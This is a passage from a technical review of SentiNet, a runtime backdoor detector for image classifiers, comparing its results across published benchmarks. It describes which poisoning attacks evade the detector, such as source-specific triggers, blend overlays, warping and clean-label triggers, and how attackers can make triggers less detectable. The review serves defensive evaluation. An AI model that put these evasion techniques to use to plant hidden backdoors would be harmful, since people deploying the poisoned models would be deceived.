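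*SentiNet* tests neither attack. Its introduction mentions seven attacks by informed adversaries, but the paper describes only six, including the poisoning of the inert patch. It gives measured success rates only for the attempts to suppress the heatmap. The claim that SentiNet withstands informed attackers therefore depends heavily on those attempts, and later results on hidden triggers weaken that claim considerably.

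### Triggers that work on one class

A source-specific trigger can work perfectly on the classes the attacker chose and still have a low fooled rate, because most test images come from other classes.

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied models trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They first trained ordinary backdoors using doctored images from a single class, and the trigger still produced the attacker's class on 55% of images from all classes. With doctored images from ten classes, this rose to 96%. On images that belonged to no class, the trigger worked at least 98.7% of the time. The network had evidently learned to recognise the trigger separately from the sign, and SentiNet's pasting test relies on this.

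Tang and colleagues then made the trigger source-specific by adding images from other classes to the training data, with the trigger present but the labels correct. In one of these models, the trigger worked on 98% of images from the chosen class and 4.7% of images from other classes.

An attacker who wants cars to misread stop signs doesn't need the sticker to work on speed-limit signs, so restricting it to stop signs barely limits the attack. This weakens Chou and colleagues' argument that evading SentiNet makes an attack less effective.

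If the clean test images are spread evenly over the 43 classes, the fooled rate should be about

(1 × 0.98 + 42 × 0.047) / 43 ≈ 0.07,

or 7%. The small harmless object in the earlier invented example scored 5%. With 100 test images, the standard error at 7% is about 2.6 percentage points, so SentiNet can't reliably tell the two apart. The inert-patch confidence stays high because the trigger is small, which puts the attacked input at the bottom right of the plane.

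Tang and colleagues found this in a test of 4,000 images, half of them with the trigger. They gave the defender the trigger's true location, so an inaccurate heatmap could not be the cause. For clean images, which have no trigger, they used a region in the centre, where the sign usually is. The attacked inputs landed among the clean ones at the bottom right of the plot.

They also measured how many clean images SentiNet would have to flag in order to catch 95% of the attacks.

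| Images | False positive rate, trigger that works on any class | False positive rate, source-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 43 classes | 0.08% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0% | 85.9% |

A detector that flagged images at random would have a 95% false positive rate at this setting. SentiNet was nearly perfect against ordinary triggers but only slightly better than chance against source-specific ones.

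Another experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests a possible remedy. The STRIP detector blends each input with other images and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. When they blended inputs only with images from the trigger's source class, STRIP's false positive rate fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on GTSRB and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10.

SentiNet could use a similar idea without knowing the source class in advance. A trigger that makes the model misclassify one stop sign should also work on others. SentiNet already looks for other classes in the picture when it trims the mask, so it could paste the candidate region only onto test images from those classes. If "stop sign" were among them, the fooled rate on stop signs should be close to 98% instead of 7%.

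This would take more test images, since 100 images spread over 43 classes provide only two or three per class, and twenty per class would require 860. The defender would also have to fit a new boundary, because clean regions might fool the model more often on similar signs than on the full mix. Tang and colleagues did not test this version, so its accuracy is unknown.

Adversarial patches can also fail to override every class, as the single-image patch in the TaintRadar tests did. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that patches tied to specific images may require a different final step, perhaps one that examines the network's internal activity as well as the two measurements.

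### Conflicting results for source-specific triggers

Qi and colleagues got a very different result on CIFAR-10 in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They used SentiNet to search training data for doctored images, gave it the trigger locations, and set the false positive rate to 5%. SentiNet caught 100% of the images with a source-specific trigger on CIFAR-10, but an average of only 22.1% on GTSRB.

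The average for GTSRB is misleading because the three runs behind it differed widely. Their standard deviation is 38.2 percentage points, almost the largest possible for three rates with that mean, so one run must have caught about 66% and the other two almost none. When Qi and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained a new model on the rest, the trigger still worked 99.7% of the time on GTSRB, compared with 1.8% on CIFAR-10.

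The number of classes may explain part of the difference between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the source class makes up a tenth of a balanced test set. If the trigger works on 98% of that class and 4.7% of the others, the fooled rate is

(1 × 0.98 + 9 × 0.047) / 10 ≈ 0.14.

This is 9 percentage points above a harmless region that scores 5%, whereas the gap on GTSRB is 2 points. The larger gap should help, but it seems too small for perfect detection. It also can't explain why Tang and colleagues found that SentiNet failed on CIFAR-10, with the same ten classes.

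A more likely explanation is that the triggers in the two studies leaked beyond their source class to different degrees. For CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues trained each model with 1,500 correctly labelled images that carried the trigger, from three classes, while Qi and colleagues used about 150, from two classes. A model trained with fewer of these images may learn to respond to the trigger in more classes. Tang and colleagues found this on GTSRB, where reducing these images from 1% to 0.1% of the training data raised the leakage from 4.7% to 12.1%.

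Suppose that in the CIFAR-10 models of Qi and colleagues, the trigger worked on 5% of images from the two classes with correctly labelled examples and on half of the images from the six remaining classes. Leaving out test images that already belong to the attacker's class, the fooled rate would be

(1 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.50) / 9 ≈ 0.45.

A small trigger with a fooled rate of 45% would be well above the curve, and SentiNet would catch it easily. Half is a guess, but not an extreme one, because the trigger in the GTSRB experiment worked on 55% of all images when the training data had no correctly labelled images with the trigger. Differences in leakage between training runs could also explain why SentiNet caught about 66% of the doctored images in one GTSRB run and almost none in the other two.

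Qi and colleagues do not report how often their source-specific triggers worked on other classes, so the leakage explanation is an inference. The two studies also used different networks for CIFAR-10, which may have affected how the models learned the trigger. Measuring the trigger's success rate on each class would show whether leakage is the cause. If it is, the 100% result depends on the trigger being less specific than the attacker intended, and a defender could not expect the same result against a more careful attacker.

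## What later benchmarks found

The mixed results on source-specific triggers come from a much larger comparison in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, where Qi and colleagues tested SentiNet and 13 other existing defences on up to 11 backdoor attacks. Many of the triggers don't resemble stickers. Some are faint patterns over the whole image, and others change from one image to the next.

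### SentiNet as a filter for training data

Qi and colleagues used SentiNet to clean a training set instead of checking live images. They trained a ResNet-18 on data that contained doctored images, deleted the training images that SentiNet flagged, and trained a new model on the rest. Speed matters less here than in a moving car, and false alarms do less harm because a model can usually be trained well without some of its images.

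The researchers used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, and GTSRB, with 39,211. All the images were 32 by 32 pixels. They doctored as few images as each attack allowed, since a careful attacker would do the same. For most attacks on CIFAR-10 this was 0.3% of the training set, or 150 images. They repeated every experiment three times.

A later benchmark set SentiNet's false positive rate to 5%. On CIFAR-10, that means deleting about 2,500 clean images to find 150 doctored ones, so even if SentiNet caught all 150, only 6% of the deleted images would be doctored. Even so, when the data contained no attack, filtering lowered the retrained model's accuracy only from 94.1% to 93.4%.

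A later benchmark used a version of SentiNet that differed from the published one in several ways. For patch triggers, the benchmark gave SentiNet the patch's location. This was a lot of help for a method that, according to the abstract of *SentiNet*, needs no "preknowledge of an attack".

For other images, the benchmark's mask covered the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM values, which is always about 154 of the 1,024 pixels. Chou and colleagues instead kept every cell that reached 15% of the heatmap's maximum, so their mask can cover a few cells or most of the picture, depending on how concentrated the evidence is. Inert-patch confidence depends largely on how much of the picture the region hides, so it is less informative to the defender when every region is the same size.

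Qi and colleagues also chose the cut-off for raising an alarm to fit the 5% target for false positives, so they did not test SentiNet's own rule for setting the tolerance. The false positive rate is 5.0% with no variation in all 22 rows of their results. If they had set the cut-off with the 2,000 clean images they reserved for the defender, the rate would have varied by about half a percentage point between runs. They probably used the clean training images instead, which a real defender could not do without knowing which images were clean. However, an error of half a point would hardly change the scores.

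### Scores for each kind of trigger

Qi and colleagues tested the blending detector STRIP on the same data. They set its false positive rate to about 10%, so it could flag twice as many clean images as SentiNet.

The table gives the average share of doctored images that each detector caught, in percent. It leaves out the source-specific trigger.

| Attack | Trigger | SentiNet, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SentiNet, GTSRB | STRIP, GTSRB |
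|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | fixed patch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Trojan | patch optimised to excite chosen neurons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Adap-Patch | patch, with some triggered images labelled correctly | 94.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Dynamic | different pattern for each image | 100 | 99.8 | 79.7 | 96.9 |
| CL | added to images that keep their correct labels | 2.0 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
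| SIG | faint stripes, correct labels | 34.0 | 97.5 | 0.1 | 51.6 |
| Blend | transparent overlay on the whole image | 2.2 | 14.0 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Adap-Blend | overlay, with some triggered images labelled correctly | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| WaNet | slight warping of the whole image | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| ISSBA | invisible pattern, different for each image | 9.7 | 67.4 | not tested | not tested |

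Deleting 5% of the images at random would catch 5% of the doctored ones. SentiNet's scores for CL, WaNet and Adap-Blend, and its CIFAR-10 score for Blend, are therefore worse than chance. For STRIP, chance is about 10%.

Qi and colleagues count a detector as successful if it catches more than 80% of the doctored images. Including the source-specific trigger, SentiNet and STRIP each succeeded in 8 of 20 tests, and five of those tests were the same. SentiNet's other three successes were against Adap-Patch on both datasets and the source-specific trigger on CIFAR-10. STRIP's were against CL and SIG on CIFAR-10 and Dynamic on GTSRB. A defender might therefore detect more attacks by running both.

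### What the patch scores measure

SentiNet and STRIP differ most clearly on Adap-Patch, an attack that adds triggered images with correct labels to the training data so that the trigger has a less dominant effect on the model. STRIP blends the whole image with another one, which weakens the trigger further. SentiNet pastes the patch at full strength, which probably explains why it still caught nearly all of the triggered images. Qi and colleagues write that SentiNet becomes less effective when a trigger is less dominant, but their results for Adap-Patch hardly support this.

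On GTSRB, Adap-Patch fooled the undefended model on only 53.4% of test images, yet SentiNet detected every doctored training image. This suggests that the pasting test can detect a patch even when it works only about half the time.

However, SentiNet did not have to find these patches, so the scores show only that pasting can expose a patch once the defender knows where it is. They don't measure how often Grad-CAM would have found it, which is a serious omission because heatmaps are coarse at this image size. The complete method's detection rate is therefore likely to be lower than 100%.

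The description of the test is also unclear about the clean images. Read literally, it means that SentiNet received the patch location for attacked images and a Grad-CAM region for all others. A 3-by-3 patch covers 9 pixels, while the Grad-CAM region covers about 154. The larger region hides more of the picture and lowers the inert-patch confidence, so the size difference alone would help separate attacked images from clean ones. A fairer test would use the same procedure for both.

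### Triggers that cover the whole image

The low scores for Blend and WaNet are less surprising, because a region with 15% of the pixels contains only part of a trigger that covers the whole image.

This could also explain why some scores are below chance. On CIFAR-10, WaNet altered 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, and SentiNet caught only 2.3% of them, which is too far below 5% to be sampling error. Pasting a piece of a real dog onto another picture can make the model classify that picture as a dog, while pasting a piece of a warped image may have almost no effect. The warped image then appears less suspicious than a clean one.

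SentiNet did much better against Blend on GTSRB (42.2%) than on CIFAR-10 (2.2%). The gap may reflect the amount of poisoning rather than the dataset, because Qi and colleagues doctored 1% of the images in GTSRB and only 0.3% in CIFAR-10. Training on a larger share of doctored images may have made the model respond to smaller pieces of the overlay. The three GTSRB runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 20.2 percentage points.

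These findings don't contradict the original claims for SentiNet, which cover attacks confined to a small region, but they matter to anyone who wants to use it as a general backdoor detector.

### Clean-label attacks

In most of these attacks, the attacker changes the labels of the doctored images, but in a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, so a person who inspects the training data sees nothing wrong. For example, an attacker who wants the trigger to make the model answer "dog" adds it only to photographs of dogs.

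SentiNet has a difficulty with doctored training images that it would not have with live images. The training image really does show a dog, so Grad-CAM may highlight the dog's own features as evidence for "dog" and miss the trigger. When the attacker later puts the same trigger on a photograph of a lorry, the image contains no dog features for Grad-CAM to highlight instead.

SentiNet's 2.0% for the CL attack may therefore be better evidence of how it performs when searching training data than when checking live images. The trigger changed the undefended model's prediction on 99.8% of test images, so pasting should have exposed it if SentiNet had received its exact location. Presumably SentiNet had to rely on the heatmap, although the paper does not list which attacks it treated as patch attacks. STRIP, which does not need to locate the trigger, caught all of these images.

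### Triggers made for each image

The Dynamic and ISSBA attacks both make a new trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image might not work on another, in which case SentiNet should miss it. SentiNet missed most of the ISSBA images, but it caught all the Dynamic images on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% of them on GTSRB.

One possible explanation is that the model learned to respond to any Dynamic trigger, even on images it wasn't made for. An attacker can prevent this by training the model on mismatched triggers with correct labels. Qi and colleagues' settings include correctly labelled triggered images for WaNet and the source-specific attack, but not for Dynamic. Counting how often each Dynamic trigger still works on other images would test this explanation.

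In the original claim that SentiNet detects universal attacks, "universal" should therefore be read as describing how the trained model responds to a trigger. Even if an attacker intends the trigger for only one image, detection depends on whether the model also responds to it on others.

### Whether the backdoor survived the filter

A training filter has to remove enough doctored images to keep a model trained on the rest from learning the trigger. Qi and colleagues tested this by retraining the model after filtering and measuring how often the trigger still changed its predictions. This rate fell below 5% for the attacks that SentiNet caught almost completely, but stayed high for those it almost completely missed.

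| Attack and dataset | Doctored images caught | Trigger success before filtering | Trigger success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, GTSRB | 79.7% | 100% | 30.7% |
| Blend, GTSRB | 42.2% | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| ISSBA, CIFAR-10 | 9.7% | 100% | 34.7% |

Removing 42% of the roughly 390 doctored Blend images from the training set had almost no effect, because the remaining 225 or so were enough for the new model to learn the same backdoor.

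Against the Dynamic attack, SentiNet left about 24 of 118 doctored images in the training data. The attack's success rate then averaged 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points, which would fit one run near 85% and two near 3%. The remaining images may therefore be enough to restore a backdoor in some training runs but not others, so removing 80% of doctored images doesn't necessarily reduce the risk by 80%.

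The results in the SIG row are inconsistent. SentiNet caught an average of 34.0% of the doctored images over three runs, with a standard deviation of 57.1 points, which means it caught nearly all of them in one run and about 1% in each of the others. The model from the successful run should have lost its backdoor, but the trigger's success rate after filtering was 81.2% with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so the backdoor survived in all three. The two results may come from different sets of runs, or one of them may be wrong.

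ISSBA has the opposite problem. SentiNet caught fewer than 10% of the 1,000 doctored images, but the average and deviation after filtering are consistent with the backdoor disappearing in two of the three runs, which removing so few images should not have caused. Neither row is a sound basis for judging SentiNet. The 0.1% for SIG on GTSRB is much clearer evidence that SentiNet misses faint stripes in training data.

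Qi and colleagues proposed their own filter, confusion training, which caught more than 90% of the doctored images in all 20 tests. It continues training the model on the suspect data, mixed with clean images that have random wrong labels. The wrong labels stop the model from learning what dogs and lorries look like, but the link between the trigger and its class survives. Images whose training labels the model still predicts are therefore suspicious.

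On these results, this method is clearly the better choice for cleaning a training set. It took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 with one RTX 2080 Ti, about twice as long as an older filter. But it needs the training data and some control over training, so SentiNet's intended user, someone with only a finished model and a camera, can't use it.

### SentiNet in benchmark software

*BackdoorBench* is a public collection of attack and defence code from SCLBD, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. It includes 16 attacks and 28 defences, one of which is SentiNet. It groups SentiNet with STRIP and the newer TeCo as methods that detect backdoors while the model is in use. Detection during use is closer to SentiNet's original purpose than the training filter of Qi and colleagues.

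The project's overview lists a SentiNet script, which makes the method easier to test, but it gives no detection rates and so is not evidence that the method works. The overview also offers backdoored models and their triggered images for download, so a researcher could run several detectors on the same attacks.

The choice of images matters when testing SentiNet. The example attack in the overview puts a 3 by 3 pixel white square in the bottom right corner of a 32 by 32 image, so a poor score could be due to a coarse heatmap. SCLBD also supports Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, and eight network architectures, including a vision transformer. Running SentiNet on each, with and without giving it the true patch location, would help separate heatmap failures from failures of the pasting test.

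*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the other large collection, includes 14 defences but not SentiNet. Four of the 14 examine individual inputs: STRIP, NEO, and two methods that look for unusual activity inside the network.

NEO is closely related to SentiNet. According to TrojanZoo's *input_filtering* documentation, it covers a random part of the image with the image's main colour and checks whether the prediction changes. If it does, NEO tests whether the covered pixels work as a trigger, and flags the image if they succeed more than 80% of the time. This test resembles SentiNet's pasting test, but NEO searches by trial and error and omits the inert-patch measurement.

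NEO's search assumes that the defender knows the trigger's size, and by default it tries only 100 positions. A square of 3 by 3 pixels can occupy 900 positions in a 32 by 32 image. If NEO picks positions uniformly at random, it has about an 11% chance of covering the trigger exactly, and a 63% chance of coming within one pixel in each direction if the trigger is not at the edge. Grad-CAM can identify a likely region without trying hundreds of positions, but it needs the model's gradients. NEO needs only the model's outputs, so it would also work for a customer who rents a classifier over the internet.

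Pang and colleagues also describe triggers that would make a useful test for SentiNet. They used a ten-class version of ImageNet with 224-by-224-pixel images, where the heatmaps can be much finer than on CIFAR-10. One attack optimised the trigger and the model together. Its trigger, a 7-by-7-pixel square that was 80% transparent, worked on 96.6% of images. An ordinary BadNet trigger of the same size and transparency worked on 11.4%, which is about chance level for ten classes.

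If SentiNet cut out that optimised trigger, most of the colour in the region would come from the original photograph. Chou and colleagues found that large, partly transparent patches could escape detection. With a small, partly transparent patch, the model's confidence would stay high when an inert patch was pasted in its place, so detection would depend on whether the faint pattern still changed the model's prediction after pasting.

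### Heatmaps presented as detection tests

Some papers that introduce a new attack claim that it resists SentiNet because the bright area in Grad-CAM heatmaps of a few triggered images misses the trigger. They don't run the rest of the method.

Li and colleagues introduced the ISSBA attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020). Grad-CAM highlighted an ordinary BadNet patch but not their invisible pattern, and they took this as a sign of resistance to SentiNet. They did not paste the highlighted regions onto clean images or report a detection rate.

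A heatmap that misses the trigger suggests that SentiNet may fail, but doesn't prove it. The brightest part may be on a dog's head while the mask, which includes much weaker areas, still covers the trigger. In tests by Lin and colleagues, one set of heatmap regions overlapped poorly with the trigger but always contained the pixels that mattered. A few example images also can't show how often the mask fails.

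SentiNet can also miss a source-specific trigger at the pasting step, even when the heatmap highlights it perfectly.

Qi and colleagues later ran the missing test of SentiNet on ISSBA. SentiNet caught 9.7% of the doctored images at a false positive rate of 5%, so Li and colleagues were right that their attack largely escapes it. The Grad-CAM heatmap may not be the main reason, because each trigger is specific to one image, and pasting it onto others might have failed even if the heatmap had marked the right pixels.

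A convincing test would run SentiNet twice on the same attacked images, once with its own heatmap and once with the true trigger location, at the same false positive rate. If it caught 40% with the heatmap and 95% with the true location, the defender would know to look for a better heatmap method. If it caught 40% both times, a better heatmap would not help.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

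Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences. They didn't test or cite SentiNet. Under their categories, SentiNet would count as an online, post-training defence because it checks inputs while a finished model is in use.

The omission is partly due to how Abad and colleagues chose their papers. They searched nine leading conferences, and SentiNet appeared at a workshop. They made an exception for STRIP, which was also published outside those conferences, because it was the second most common defence used for comparison in the papers they read. SentiNet evidently was not used often enough for them to make the same exception.

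The review's criticisms of the field apply in part to the evidence on SentiNet. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, both of which contain small images, while only about 20% were evaluated on the full ImageNet dataset. The 73% figure comes from the review's introduction, and its conclusion makes the stronger claim that 73% used only those two datasets.

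Qi and colleagues' SentiNet scores all come from 32 by 32 images and one network architecture. Their ImageNet experiments covered only confusion training. The original SentiNet tests used larger images, but most of them used an older network, so the two sets of results overlap little.

Abad and colleagues found that a defence's performance can depend heavily on the dataset. The PDB defence reduced the trigger's success rate below 10% on MNIST while keeping accuracy near 99%, but it failed completely on ImageNet. Only one of the defences they tested removed the backdoors on ImageNet and kept the model accurate.

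SentiNet might not follow the same pattern. Larger images can give it finer heatmaps, and more classes make it less likely that a test image already belongs to the predicted class. But a defender working with ImageNet would not have the patch locations that Qi and colleagues supplied. Their patch scores could therefore overstate or understate how well SentiNet would work in a real system.

The review also found that most papers test simple, visible patches. This criticism applies to the original SentiNet tests, but much less to the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, which includes overlays, warping and triggers made for each image. This range is the best reason to take the benchmark seriously, even though SentiNet received help with patches.

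Only about 5% of the papers report running times. Chou and colleagues reported one, but it relied on an optimistic assumption. Qi and colleagues give times for confusion training and one older filter, but not for SentiNet. With 100 clean test images and one candidate region per image, filtering CIFAR-10 would take about ten million predictions, which is feasible for a one-off job on small images. Filtering ImageNet's 1.3 million training images the same way would take about 260 million.

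Abad and colleagues recommend repeating experiments and reporting how much the results vary. When they repeated one BadNet attack ten times on CIFAR-100, the trigger's success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences. Only the standard deviations across three runs revealed the problem with SIG. But when SentiNet catches almost everything in one run and almost nothing in the next, three runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome will occur.
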